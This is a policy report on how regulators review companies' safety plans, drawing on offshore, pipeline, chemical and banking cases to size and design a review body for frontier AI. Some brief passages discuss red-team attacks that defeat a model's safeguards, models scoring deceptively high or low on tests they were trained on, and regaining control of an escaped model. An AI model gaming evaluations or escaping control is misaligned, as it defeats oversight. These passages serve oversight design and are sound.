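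The law kept delegation, and some of the old pressure remained. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that the company could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### Piper Alpha and the duty to get a safety case accepted

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

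Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the explosion, and Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. The inspectors belonged to the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and requiring a safety case for every installation.

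Regulations of 1992 put this into effect. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controlled them, and describe how people could shelter and escape. A new installation couldn't operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get theirs accepted.

British platforms have had no comparable disaster since, which is encouraging but limited evidence that safety cases work. Offshore production in British waters had run for 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If safety cases made no difference and such disasters happened at random about once every 21 years, there would still be a 23% chance of none in the 31 years since November 1995. That figure is rough, because it relies on a rate estimated from one accident and the number and age of the platforms have changed.

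Smaller incidents give a better measure because there are more of them. HSE records show fewer serious gas leaks than in the 1990s. But operators also fitted emergency valves to their pipelines under a separate rule, and British production has declined, so the safety case can't be the only cause. Acceptance of a safety case didn't guarantee good maintenance. In a programme from 2004 to 2007, the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found widespread neglect of equipment that their safety cases relied on.

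### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 had a safety case. It had just refuelled in mid-air, and fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had presented its part of the work as complete while leaving 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this.

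The project team had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The Nimrod case shows that having an independent reviewer can make little difference. The reviewer, QinetiQ, worked for the team that wanted the project finished, whereas an HSE inspector could refuse to accept a safety case and keep a platform shut. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness regulator for military aircraft, which the ministry set up in 2010. He also wanted shorter documents that the people who operate an aircraft could understand and use.

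### Why famous accidents can mislead

The Piper Alpha, Nimrod and MAX accidents all led to long public inquiries because people died. When a reviewer prevents an accident, there is usually no inquiry. Few people outside the nuclear industry have heard of NuScale's boron problem, for example. Harm from excessive caution is even harder to find, since nobody can list the safe designs that companies abandoned because of the cost of review.

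The MAX case alone can't show whether delegation makes aircraft less safe on average. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and much of their fleet was certified under the same delegated system as the MAX. That record doesn't excuse the failures over MCAS, and it doesn't show that delegation is harmless, because many other things made flying safer in those years, such as pilot training and air traffic control.

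Accident investigators also know what went wrong, so they can easily pick out the warning that mattered in old files. The original reviewer saw that warning among hundreds of others. A fair comparison would include designs with similar warnings that never caused an accident.

### What AI reviewers can borrow

The EPR case shows one way to handle some of the measurement problems in AI. If a developer can't show that a model will reliably follow instructions, a reviewer can require protection that works even if the model doesn't follow them. For a hazardous hacking test, this might mean running the agents on computers with no physical connection to the internet. The reviewer would still need to check the isolation, but engineers understand networks much better than they understand a model's goals.

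The Boeing 737 MAX shows why approval should apply to a particular function and lapse when that function changes. Boeing greatly expanded what the plane's MCAS flight-control software could do but kept the same name. AI developers can make similar changes by giving a model new tools or more time to think, as in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. A regulator could require developers to report such changes and have one team assess their combined effect.

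Other parts of the older regimes depend on designs changing slowly. A 42-month review of an OpenAI model that began in December 2023 would run until June 2027, but the company has already released several newer generations. A regulator reviewing AI models would have to work much faster and reuse earlier findings, as the NRC could with NuScale's second design. Findings might carry over less well between AI models, because retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend.

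The NRC's advisers could also reason from known physics. They knew that boiling water leaves boron behind, so they could work out where the diluted water would go in a reactor that nobody had built. No comparable theory predicts how an AI model will respond to an untested request.

Engineers also have failure records for many valves and pumps. NuScale's emergency valves were new, so the company had to test them, and the committee wanted further tests for deposits and wear over time. Unlike deposits and wear, people attacking an AI safeguard adapt to its design, so a failure rate from last month's tests may already be too low.

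Finally, a reactor has a single purpose, and an aircraft's certificate limits its speed, weight and altitude. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing software and advising on chemistry, so reviewers cannot list every hazard. They could narrow the task by approving specific uses, such as letting a developer's own engineers use a model for coding without internet access. Each additional use, or a public release, would then need its own safety case.

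## Where regulators rely on the operator's own plan: drilling, pipelines, chemical plants and banks

The state laws on AI are a form of what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation, in which companies write their own plans. Older industries offer evidence of what happens after the plans are written, because their regulators have handled them in very different ways. Some regulators approved a plan without seriously examining it, some checked that the company had a proper process for managing risk, and others judged the plan's content and could reject it.

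### BP's plans for the Gulf of Mexico

Before 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated American offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it. BP gave MMS a plan for its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and a separate plan for responding to oil spills anywhere in the region.

MMS approved the well plan on 6 April 2009. According to Soraghan (2010), a reporter for Greenwire, the agency also approved every other current plan in which a company claimed that a deepwater spill would have no significant effects. BP's well plan contained no scenario for a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well). A BP spokesman told Bloomberg Businessweek (2010) that the regional plan had enough detail to deal with a blowout.

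The regional plan didn't explain how to stop a deepwater blowout either, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, a group that supports whistleblowers in public agencies. BP had relied on one document to fill a gap in the other, and MMS had approved both, although an official who read them together could have seen that neither gave a method.

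On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was closing up the Macondo well in 4,992 feet of water. The fire killed eleven people (Council on Environmental Quality, *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies*, 2010). BP and the government took 87 days to stop the oil leak.

Journalists and campaigners then found errors in BP's spill plan. It listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the local wildlife, though none of them live in the Gulf, and it named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. Mother Jones (2010) reported that the 583-page document also gave the address of a Japanese home shopping site.

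BP had copied material from an earlier plan intended for the Arctic, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had filed nearly identical plans that also mentioned walruses. Representative Ed Markey told the companies' chief executives that the only technology they seemed to rely on was "the Xerox machine", according to the Center.

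The walruses in BP's plan are good evidence that nobody at MMS had read it carefully, but a diligent proofreader could have had BP delete them and then approved a plan that was just as useless. The serious faults were harder to see. BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day from the water, several times what the well released at its peak, but skimming boats collected about 3% of the oil. To challenge BP's claim, an official would have needed to know how skimmers perform in open water.

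The government had some of the necessary knowledge. In an environmental assessment for a Shell drilling project in 2000, officials could have read that regaining control of a deepwater well "may be a problem", because the operator might have to cap it on the seabed. A regulator sees every company's filings, so when one company admits a risk, the regulator can use that to question another company's confident claims, but MMS apparently didn't do so.

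A better spill plan would have shortened the disaster but wouldn't have prevented the explosion. Even if MMS had rejected the plan over the walruses, the skimmers and the missing blowout method, the eleven workers might still have died. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well wasn't sealed, and federal rules didn't require that test or explain how to carry it out.

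### Audits of drilling companies' safety systems

The Interior Department abolished MMS and separated safety regulation from revenue collection. It also required companies to show that they had access to equipment for capping a deepwater well. The industry built such equipment within months of the spill, which suggests that the gap in BP's plan could have been filled.

In October 2010, the department required each offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). The operator must analyse its hazards, write operating procedures, train its workers, manage changes and investigate accidents. Companies could at first use their own staff to audit their systems, but a second rule in 2013 required independent auditors.

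*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies expert committee's study of pipeline and offshore regulation, reports that an operator needs an outside audit within two years of starting its system and another every three years after that. The American regulator doesn't approve the system in advance, as British and Norwegian regulators do with offshore safety plans. Those regulators keep large expert staffs to examine the plans and work with companies to improve them. The American agency has trouble hiring technical specialists and uses outside audits partly to compensate.

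An auditor can discover that a company never trained its crew or ignored its own rule on changing a well's design. But a company can also document a poor decision thoroughly. In the worst cases, the paperwork is extensive but has little connection to what workers do, which people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

It is hard to tell how much the new system has helped. As the National Academies point out, many drilling contractors already worked in countries with similar rules, so they may have changed little when the United States adopted its own.

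### The wrong pipe in San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline exploded beneath a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 houses. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

PG&E had a written plan for preventing this. Since 2004, federal rules had required operators of gas transmission lines to identify the sections where a rupture could hurt many people, assess what might cause one, and inspect and repair the pipe. Operators kept these "integrity management" plans on file. The federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), didn't approve them beforehand, but inspectors could review them later. The California Public Utilities Commission did most of the inspecting in that state.

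The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in August 2011. The pipe, which PG&E's database listed as seamless, was made of several short pieces that a construction crew had joined in 1956. Some of the pieces had seams welded only from the outside, and a crack in one seam grew over the decades until the seam burst.

Because the database wrongly listed the pipe as seamless, PG&E had no reason to look for a seam defect. It chose an inspection method that finds corrosion on the outside of a pipe but can't detect a bad weld. Its staff could follow the plan correctly on that section every year without getting closer to finding the crack. The NTSB called the programme deficient and ineffective, and said PG&E's own reviews of it were superficial.

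The NTSB concluded that the state regulator's failure to notice these weaknesses contributed to the accident. It also criticised PHMSA for weak supervision of the state. Both regulators had exempted old pipelines from a rule requiring operators to test a line with high-pressure water before using it. Such a test would probably have burst the bad weld while the pipe held no gas.

The hypothetical AI developer whose model scored 42% made a similar mistake by using a test that couldn't reveal what the model knew. In both cases, an auditor has to ask whether the test could have detected the danger.

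The NTSB wanted auditors to go some way in that direction. It recommended that they verify how an operator ensures its data are complete and accurate, compare the operator's leaks and failures with its predictions of risk, and set goals to check at the next audit. An auditor can do most of this without redesigning the pipeline. For example, she might pick 20 sections from the database and ask for the original purchase records.

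PHMSA responded slowly on the old pipes. A 2019 rule gave operators until 2035, 25 years after the explosion, to confirm a safe pressure for lines without adequate test records. The agency has also made the planning rules more specific, partly because operators found the original requirements ambiguous, according to the National Academies.

California punished PG&E much faster, imposing a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015. In 2016, a federal jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The state's penalty was far larger than the $1 million per violation that S.B. 53 allows, but both punishments came after eight people had died.

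### Chemical plants and a queue of 3,120 plans

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) stronger powers over chemical plants. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, a plant holding dangerous chemicals had to plan how to prevent theft and sabotage. DHS judged the plan against 18 standards on matters such as controlling access, deterring theft and protecting computers. Each standard set a goal and let the plant choose how to reach it.

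Congress also allowed DHS to reject a plan only for failing to meet the standards, not for lacking a particular measure. A plant without a fence could pass if it had another way to keep intruders out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a university laboratory with hazardous chemicals, where locks on the building would make more sense than a wall around the campus. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could reject a developer's safeguards as too weak against theft of the model's weights without dictating which security product the company must buy.

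DHS read each plan, inspected the site and decided whether to approve the plan. It then had to return to check compliance. This process properly reviewed whether each plan was adequate, but it was extremely slow. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2012) reported a complaint from the House Appropriations Committee that year that DHS might need almost seven years to finish with more than 4,500 facilities. The committee noted that the Coast Guard had got ships and ports to assess their weaknesses and write security plans in under two years.

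The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found about 3,120 plans awaiting approval in April 2013. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so GAO estimated that clearing the backlog could take another seven to nine years. By August, DHS had approved plans for 182 of the 4,298 covered facilities, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *SSP Authorization Backlog* (2013).

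One cause was that DHS specialists reviewed the parts of a plan one after another, so a delay over computer security held up everyone else. DHS then had teams review different parts at the same time. Officials thought this was a great improvement, but they couldn't measure it because they had kept no data on the old process.

The new method and other changes helped. In July 2015, GAO estimated that DHS needed only another 9 to 12 months, according to HSToday, a publication on homeland security. To clear the original queue by that date, DHS would have had to approve about 80 plans a month, roughly twice the rate it had expected in 2013. Congress had meanwhile created a faster route that let lower-risk plants certify that they had adopted a set list of measures. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) expected this to speed up approvals, but hardly any plants used it, so it can't explain much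 of the improvement.

A regulator that judges plans well can still leave the public at risk if it has no time to check whether operators follow them. While DHS was reviewing chemical plants' plans, it inspected few of the plants, and had completed only 83 compliance inspections by the time of GAO's 2015 report. Of the first 69 plants it inspected, 34 weren't fully following their approved plans.

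Some dangerous plants weren't in the queue for review. In April 2013, a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. It held far more ammonium nitrate than the threshold for reporting to DHS, but its owner had never filed a report, so DHS didn't know about the company and couldn't judge its plan. An AI regulator would find companies more easily, since training a frontier model takes computing facilities that are hard to hide, though a company might still dispute whether its model crosses the legal threshold.

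The standards also became outdated. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that DHS hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. By then the programme covered about 3,300 facilities, and some no longer found the guidance relevant.

In July 2023, Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. Mitch and colleagues note that the government could then no longer enforce the rules. Plants immediately lost their legal duty to follow the plans, which officials had spent years learning to review. ARI's proposal for AI has a nine-year limit, so it carries the same risk.

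### Living wills for banks

Banking regulators have a stronger way to reject a plan. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without a government rescue or wider panic. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review these plans. If both agencies find a plan not credible, the bank must fix it by a deadline. If it doesn't, they can raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth. If the plan still isn't fixed two years later, they can order the bank to sell parts of its business.

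In August 2014, regulators criticized the plans that eleven large banks had written for their own bankruptcy. The regulators said the banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and other regulators would behave in a crisis, and had failed to identify the changes that would make the banks easier to wind down. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, said the plans offered "no credible or clear path through bankruptcy".

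The FDIC formally found all eleven plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join it, and legal penalties required a joint finding. The agencies told the banks to submit better plans in July 2015. Requiring two agencies to agree protects a company from one regulator's mistake, but it also lets the more reluctant agency block action.

In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They published letters explaining each deficiency and gave the banks until 1 October to fix them. The agencies disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, with only one agency finding each plan not credible.

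Four of the five banks succeeded. In December, the agencies found that Wells Fargo hadn't fixed two problems, one of them concerning services that its businesses shared. They barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies, and threatened to cap the size of its existing non-bank businesses if it didn't submit a satisfactory plan by 31 March 2017. Wells Fargo did so, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

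The review led banks to change their operations as well as their plans. They closed unnecessary subsidiaries, moved cash to the parts of the business that would need it in a crisis, and rewrote contracts so that essential services such as computing would continue if the parent company failed. Many also agreed to rules that stop trading partners from immediately cancelling certain contracts with a failing bank. Banks might have made some of these changes without the review, because other regulations also gave them reason to.

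This review was effective because the agencies told each bank what was wrong, set a deadline for fixing it, and could impose a penalty that hurt the bank's business without shutting it down. Wells Fargo's restrictions lasted about four months. A similar penalty for an AI developer might stop it from training a larger model until it had fixed its plan, while customers kept using the models already on sale.

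### What the 2023 bank failures tested

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and were trying to take out another $100 billion that morning. Signature Bank failed two days later. The government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading. First Republic failed in May, and JPMorgan Chase bought it.

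None of the three banks came under the joint review that Wells Fargo had failed. In 2018, Congress had raised the general threshold for that review from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a little over $200 billion. The bank itself had filed a different kind of plan with the FDIC, but not until December 2022. Because the joint review didn't cover these banks, their failures are only weak evidence against using it for the largest ones. The failures do strongly suggest that lawmakers can set a threshold too high, since Congress had treated these banks as able to fail safely without special planning and regulators then decided that they couldn't.

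Swiss regulators had supervised resolution planning at Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, for years. When the bank neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS with public support instead of using the resolution plan. Even a workable plan may look too risky to the officials who have to start it in a crisis.

No large American bank has failed since its plan went through the full joint review, so regulators have never seen one of these plans work. They can still judge whether a bank's assumptions are reasonable and whether it has enough cash in the right place. An AI regulator likewise wouldn't know whether a developer's plan for regaining control of an escaped model would work, but it could at least require rehearsals, such as shutting down a group of test agents and measuring how long it takes.

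### Approval, process and content

| | What officials did with the plan | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | Approved it, apparently without reading it carefully | BP had no method for stopping a deepwater blowout | Outside audits of safety systems, and proof of access to capping equipment |
| Gas pipelines | Inspected the company's process after it was in use | PG&E relied on wrong data and an unsuitable inspection method | More detailed planning rules and a deadline for old pipes |
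| Chemical plants | Judged the content and could reject it | Reviews took years, and many plants didn't follow approved plans | Faster reviews, until the programme lapsed |
| Largest banks | Judged the content and could restrict the bank's business | Eleven banks first filed plans with unrealistic assumptions | Simpler corporate structures and better access to cash |

Approving plans without examining them may be worse than not approving them at all. BP's spokesman could defend the company by citing a plan the government had accepted, and people who relied on that acceptance had less reason to ask questions. California avoids this danger because no official approves a developer's safety plan. New York could create it if its new office published favourable remarks about plans it had only skimmed.

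Checking the process is more useful, especially where companies neglect ordinary work. Illinois's auditors will do roughly this from 2028. San Bruno shows how they could use the same powers more fully, for example by tracing a developer's published test score back to the logs and confirming that staff tested the right version of the model.

Judging a plan's content catches different faults than checking compliance does, but this helps only if the reviewer can act on them. DHS could reject a chemical plant's plan, and the banking agencies could limit Wells Fargo's acquisitions. Among the bodies that oversee AI developers, the European Commission comes closest to having such powers, while New York's new office has no similar ones.

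Reviewing AI plans would probably not create a queue as long as the chemical programme's, because there are few developers. METR's survey covered twelve, while DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 chemical plants' plans a month. If an AI plan took ten times as much work as a plant's, a similar staff could finish all twelve in about four months. It is less certain that the staff would understand the plans.

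### Evidence that planning can help

Disasters give a one-sided picture of plan-based rules, so statistics are a useful check. The best statistical evidence comes from laws on toxic pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted such laws in the 1990s. The laws required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk, but didn't tell them which equipment to install or how far to cut their pollution. In Massachusetts, a plant had to write a plan but didn't have to carry it out.

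Bennear used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over several years. She compared changes at plants covered by the laws with those at plants in other states, so that a national trend, such as cleaner technology, wouldn't look like an effect of the laws. Plants that had to plan cut the weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

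According to published summaries of the research, plants released nearly 30% less of the chemicals than they otherwise would have, though the effect faded after about six years. This is a large effect for a law that mainly required people to think through and write down a plan.

One likely reason is that managers found savings they had overlooked. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it. AI developers have fewer such savings to find, since delaying a release or spending more on security usually costs money. The effect may also fade because managers fix the easy problems first. The National Academies cite Bennear's work and other research when they warn that planning can become a paperwork exercise over time.

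The study has other limits. Plants reported their own releases, and a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected pollution, such as stricter inspectors or more concerned voters. Bennear's comparison over time removes differences that stayed constant, but not ones that changed when the laws were passed.

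A plant that reports its own releases can appear cleaner by measuring less carefully. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on similar state programmes, explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A related paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This suggests that companies take a plan more seriously when someone can check the result.

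When the NTSB reviewed the pipeline planning rules in 2015, it found no evidence that accidents overall had declined in the areas the rules were meant to protect, although failures from corrosion and faulty materials had stayed low. Planning probably helped most with the dangers that operators already knew how to inspect for.

Some companies also avoid the rules. The National Academies describe a study of chemical risk plans in which smaller firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the legal threshold. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

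Coglianese (2019), who served on the National Academies committee, presented its report to federal pipeline advisers and quoted its remark on the "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" about how different kinds of regulation perform. Bennear's study is good evidence that compulsory planning can change behaviour, but it can't show whether planning will prevent a rare disaster, or how much safer companies become when an official can reject their plans.

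### What happens when companies vouch for themselves

Mitch and colleagues looked for more general lessons in seven American security regimes, including those for chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records and defence contractors. These regimes protect data and equipment from attackers, so they are closest to the part of an AI safety plan that covers the theft of model weights.

The study's firmest conclusion is that companies often fail to do what they say unless someone independent checks. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When its inspector general audited a sample in 2019, some contractors had no multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing hospitals and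 insurers instead of relying on self-assessments.

Outside checks also had problems. Some of the scanning tools that assessors used on companies handling card payments missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. In a programme that approves cloud computing services for the government, reviews took so long that some agencies used unapproved services. An AI developer's customers might similarly switch to an unreviewed foreign model if a slow review kept a popular one off the official market.

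The RAND researchers consider it critical that a regulator reviews and approves a company's plan when rules let the company choose its own methods, because companies may otherwise spend too little. They also acknowledge that two reviewers may disagree about what is sufficient, and that such reviews are hard to expand to thousands of companies. They could not say which regime produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies resist attack.

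Their strictest option for AI would combine several of the stronger features in these cases. Developers of high-risk models would submit security plans to a new federal institute, which would approve them, inspect the companies and run its own simulated attacks. The institute could suspend a developer's operations for serious failures. The researchers think this option may be justified if lawmakers believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that weaker rules may be enough otherwise. They don't say that Congress should choose it over the lighter options.

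## The staff, powers and procedure a competent review body needs

Existing public bodies have only some of what the institute proposed by RAND researchers would need. Britain's AISI has skilled testers but no power to block a release, and New York's new office can't reject the plans it reads.

### Who can answer which question

The three kinds of review call for different people:

- Compliance review needs auditors, investigators and lawyers, along with software engineers who can read logs and confirm which version of a model the developer tested.
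- Adequacy review needs specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other dangerous fields, people who design tests, and risk analysts who can tell whether a threshold follows from the evidence.
- Design review needs machine learning engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities, skilled attackers, security engineers, and people who can take a safety case apart. Some of them need security clearances.

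In the hypothetical biology case, an auditor could confirm the 42% score from the records. Raising the score to 68% took an engineer who could retrain the model and connect it to other software. Only a biologist could then tell whether the model's correct answers covered the step where most amateurs fail.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found a similar pattern in older industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses complex medical devices itself, and technical specialists make up more than 70% of its auditing teams. A public body that only supervises private auditors can employ more generalists. Compliance review is therefore easier to staff, at least where the developer's promises are precise enough to check.

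### Staff, budgets and pay

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026).

The center's headcount is less clear. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts it at fewer than 200 but gives no source. If the center had 200 people and only the $10 million, it could spend just $50,000 per person, with nothing left for computing. At a more realistic $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, $10 million would pay for about 33 people.

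The center has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns left a research job at Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run the center, but the White House pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director, and other staff have left, the Associated Press reports.

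The British figure implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office that year, but many of them worked on research funding, the wider use of AI and other parts of the AI Act, which left far fewer to examine frontier models.

The American states are only starting to build review capacity. New York's office takes on its duties in January 2027 and will rely partly on university researchers. California divides the work among its emergency services office, the Government Operations Agency and the Attorney General, none of which was set up as a testing laboratory.

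Government pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary American civil service scale stops just short of $200,000, and in 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. A senior researcher at a leading developer can earn several times as much, counting shares. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1989 by letting the federal banking regulators set their own pay scales, and it could do the same for an AI review body.

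### An estimate from nine older regimes

Stein and colleagues studied when governments do their own audits of companies and how many people they use. Eight of the nine cases were American, including aircraft, medical devices, accounting and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and the ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. The researchers rated each industry on factors such as the harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how sensitive the information was and how much it cost to verify a company's claims.

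Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market. The FAA, for example, is heavily involved in writing aviation audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies test AI directly for critical risks such as threats to national security, and that supervised private auditors handle governance, most security matters and standardised tests.

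They then scaled each regime's public staff to an American advanced AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Regime | Public staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting, telecoms devices and securities | 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 in each |

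They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and the top row does just multiply 40 people by more than 30. The aviation and medical device figures are a better guide because they start from much larger workforces. But the study counted the staff regulators had without assessing whether that was enough, and the aviation figure comes from the agency that failed to understand MCAS.

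Parts of the estimate are out of date. The AI industry has grown far beyond $25 billion, and if it were ten times that size, scaling by the aviation row would give 6,000 to 9,000 reviewers. But the work hasn't grown nearly as fast. METR's latest survey still covered only twelve developers' plans, so revenue is a poor way to set the size of a review body. The study also focused on audits of models and companies' systems, but some of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, so a reviewer now has to watch those tests too.

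### How many reviewers would it take?

A more direct method is to multiply the number of developers by the number of full reviews each needs per year, the number of risk areas per review, and the hours per area.

The low case covers the five companies with federal testing agreements (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). It allows 600 hours per risk area, about what the six outsiders spent on DeepMind's safety case. The high case covers all twelve developers in METR's survey and ARI's five kinds of risk. Stein and colleagues assume a single threat may need up to a dozen auditors, so the high case allows for twelve people working four 40-hour weeks each, or 1,920 hours in total. The other figures are assumptions.

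| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 12 |
| Full reviews per developer each year | 3 | 6 |
| Risk areas per review | 3 | 5 |
| Reviewer-hours per risk area | 600 | 1,920 |
| Total hours a year | 27,000 | 691,200 |
| Full-time reviewers, at 1,800 hours a year | 15 | 384 |
| All staff, if three-quarters are reviewers | 20 | 512 |
| Yearly cost, at $300,000 per person | $6 million | $154 million |

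The low case underestimates the staff needed, because those 600 hours covered only a critique of documents and no new tests. The high case probably overestimates it, since it assumes that reviewers learn nothing from one model that helps with the next. If half the work carried over, 192 reviewers would be enough. A middle case of eight developers, four reviews, four risk areas and 1,200 hours requires about 85 reviewers and 114 staff, and costs $34 million. That is more than three times CAISI's budget but less than half of AISI's.

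None of these figures includes computing, the writing of standards or permanent teams of examiners inside companies. They also average out peaks in the workload. In the low case, reviewing a single release takes 1,800 hours, or a month's work for 12 people. If three developers released models in the same month, the body would need 36 reviewers, more than twice its average of 15. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts under standing contracts for such periods.

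### Powers over models, records and people

A reviewer with "black-box" access can send requests to a model and read its answers, much as a customer does. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works inside, and "white-box" access also lets the reviewer examine the weights. A reviewer can get nearly the same benefit without taking a copy of the weights by working on the developer's computers.

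CAISI often receives models with some safeguards removed, which lets it look for abilities that an ordinary user wouldn't see. But developers provide these models voluntarily. The center can't issue subpoenas or delay a release, and a company can withdraw from its agreement at any time, according to The Next Web.

A competent reviewer would need a legal right to four things:

- the model itself, including versions without trained refusals or output filters
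- notice of each important internal use, and access to the logs that record what the model did
- original test records, so that she can check the developer's summaries
- private interviews with staff, without their managers in the room

A body with these rights would hold a list of every leading model's weaknesses, which would make it a target for spies. It would also have to keep its test questions secret, because a model trained on them could score high or low regardless of how dangerous it was. Keeping weights on the developer's premises, logging every use of confidential files and requiring clearances for the deepest tests would reduce these risks, but clearances can take months, which slows recruitment.

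The body should also be able to act in stages. It could ask for evidence, order a change, restrict a model to certain uses, and stop an activity if nothing milder would work. A regulator whose only power is a ban may hesitate to use it over a moderate fault, and companies will know this. Temporary limits like those on Wells Fargo are easier to use than a ban.

### A review from filing to reopening

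The procedure below combines the better features of the nuclear, banking and AI reviews described earlier. The right-hand column applies it to the invented developer whose model scored 42%.

| Step | What happens | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filing | The developer names the exact version and use, and submits its safety case and test records | It files the 42% score and proposes a public release with ordinary safeguards |
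| 2. Completeness check | Officials return a filing that lacks essential evidence, and the clock starts only when it is complete | They ask for a test without refusals, which gives 57% |
| 3. Questions | Reviewers list the hazards themselves before reading the developer's list, then send written questions | They ask why the threshold is 50% |
| 4. Independent testing | Reviewers test the model and attack its safeguards | With search and laboratory software, the model scores 68%, and its safeguards fail after six hours |
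| 5. Graded findings | Reviewers mark each fault as minor, significant or critical | The weak safeguards are critical, and the unexplained threshold is significant |
| 6. Reply | The developer corrects mistakes, adds evidence or changes the system | It offers to limit advanced biology answers to vetted laboratories |
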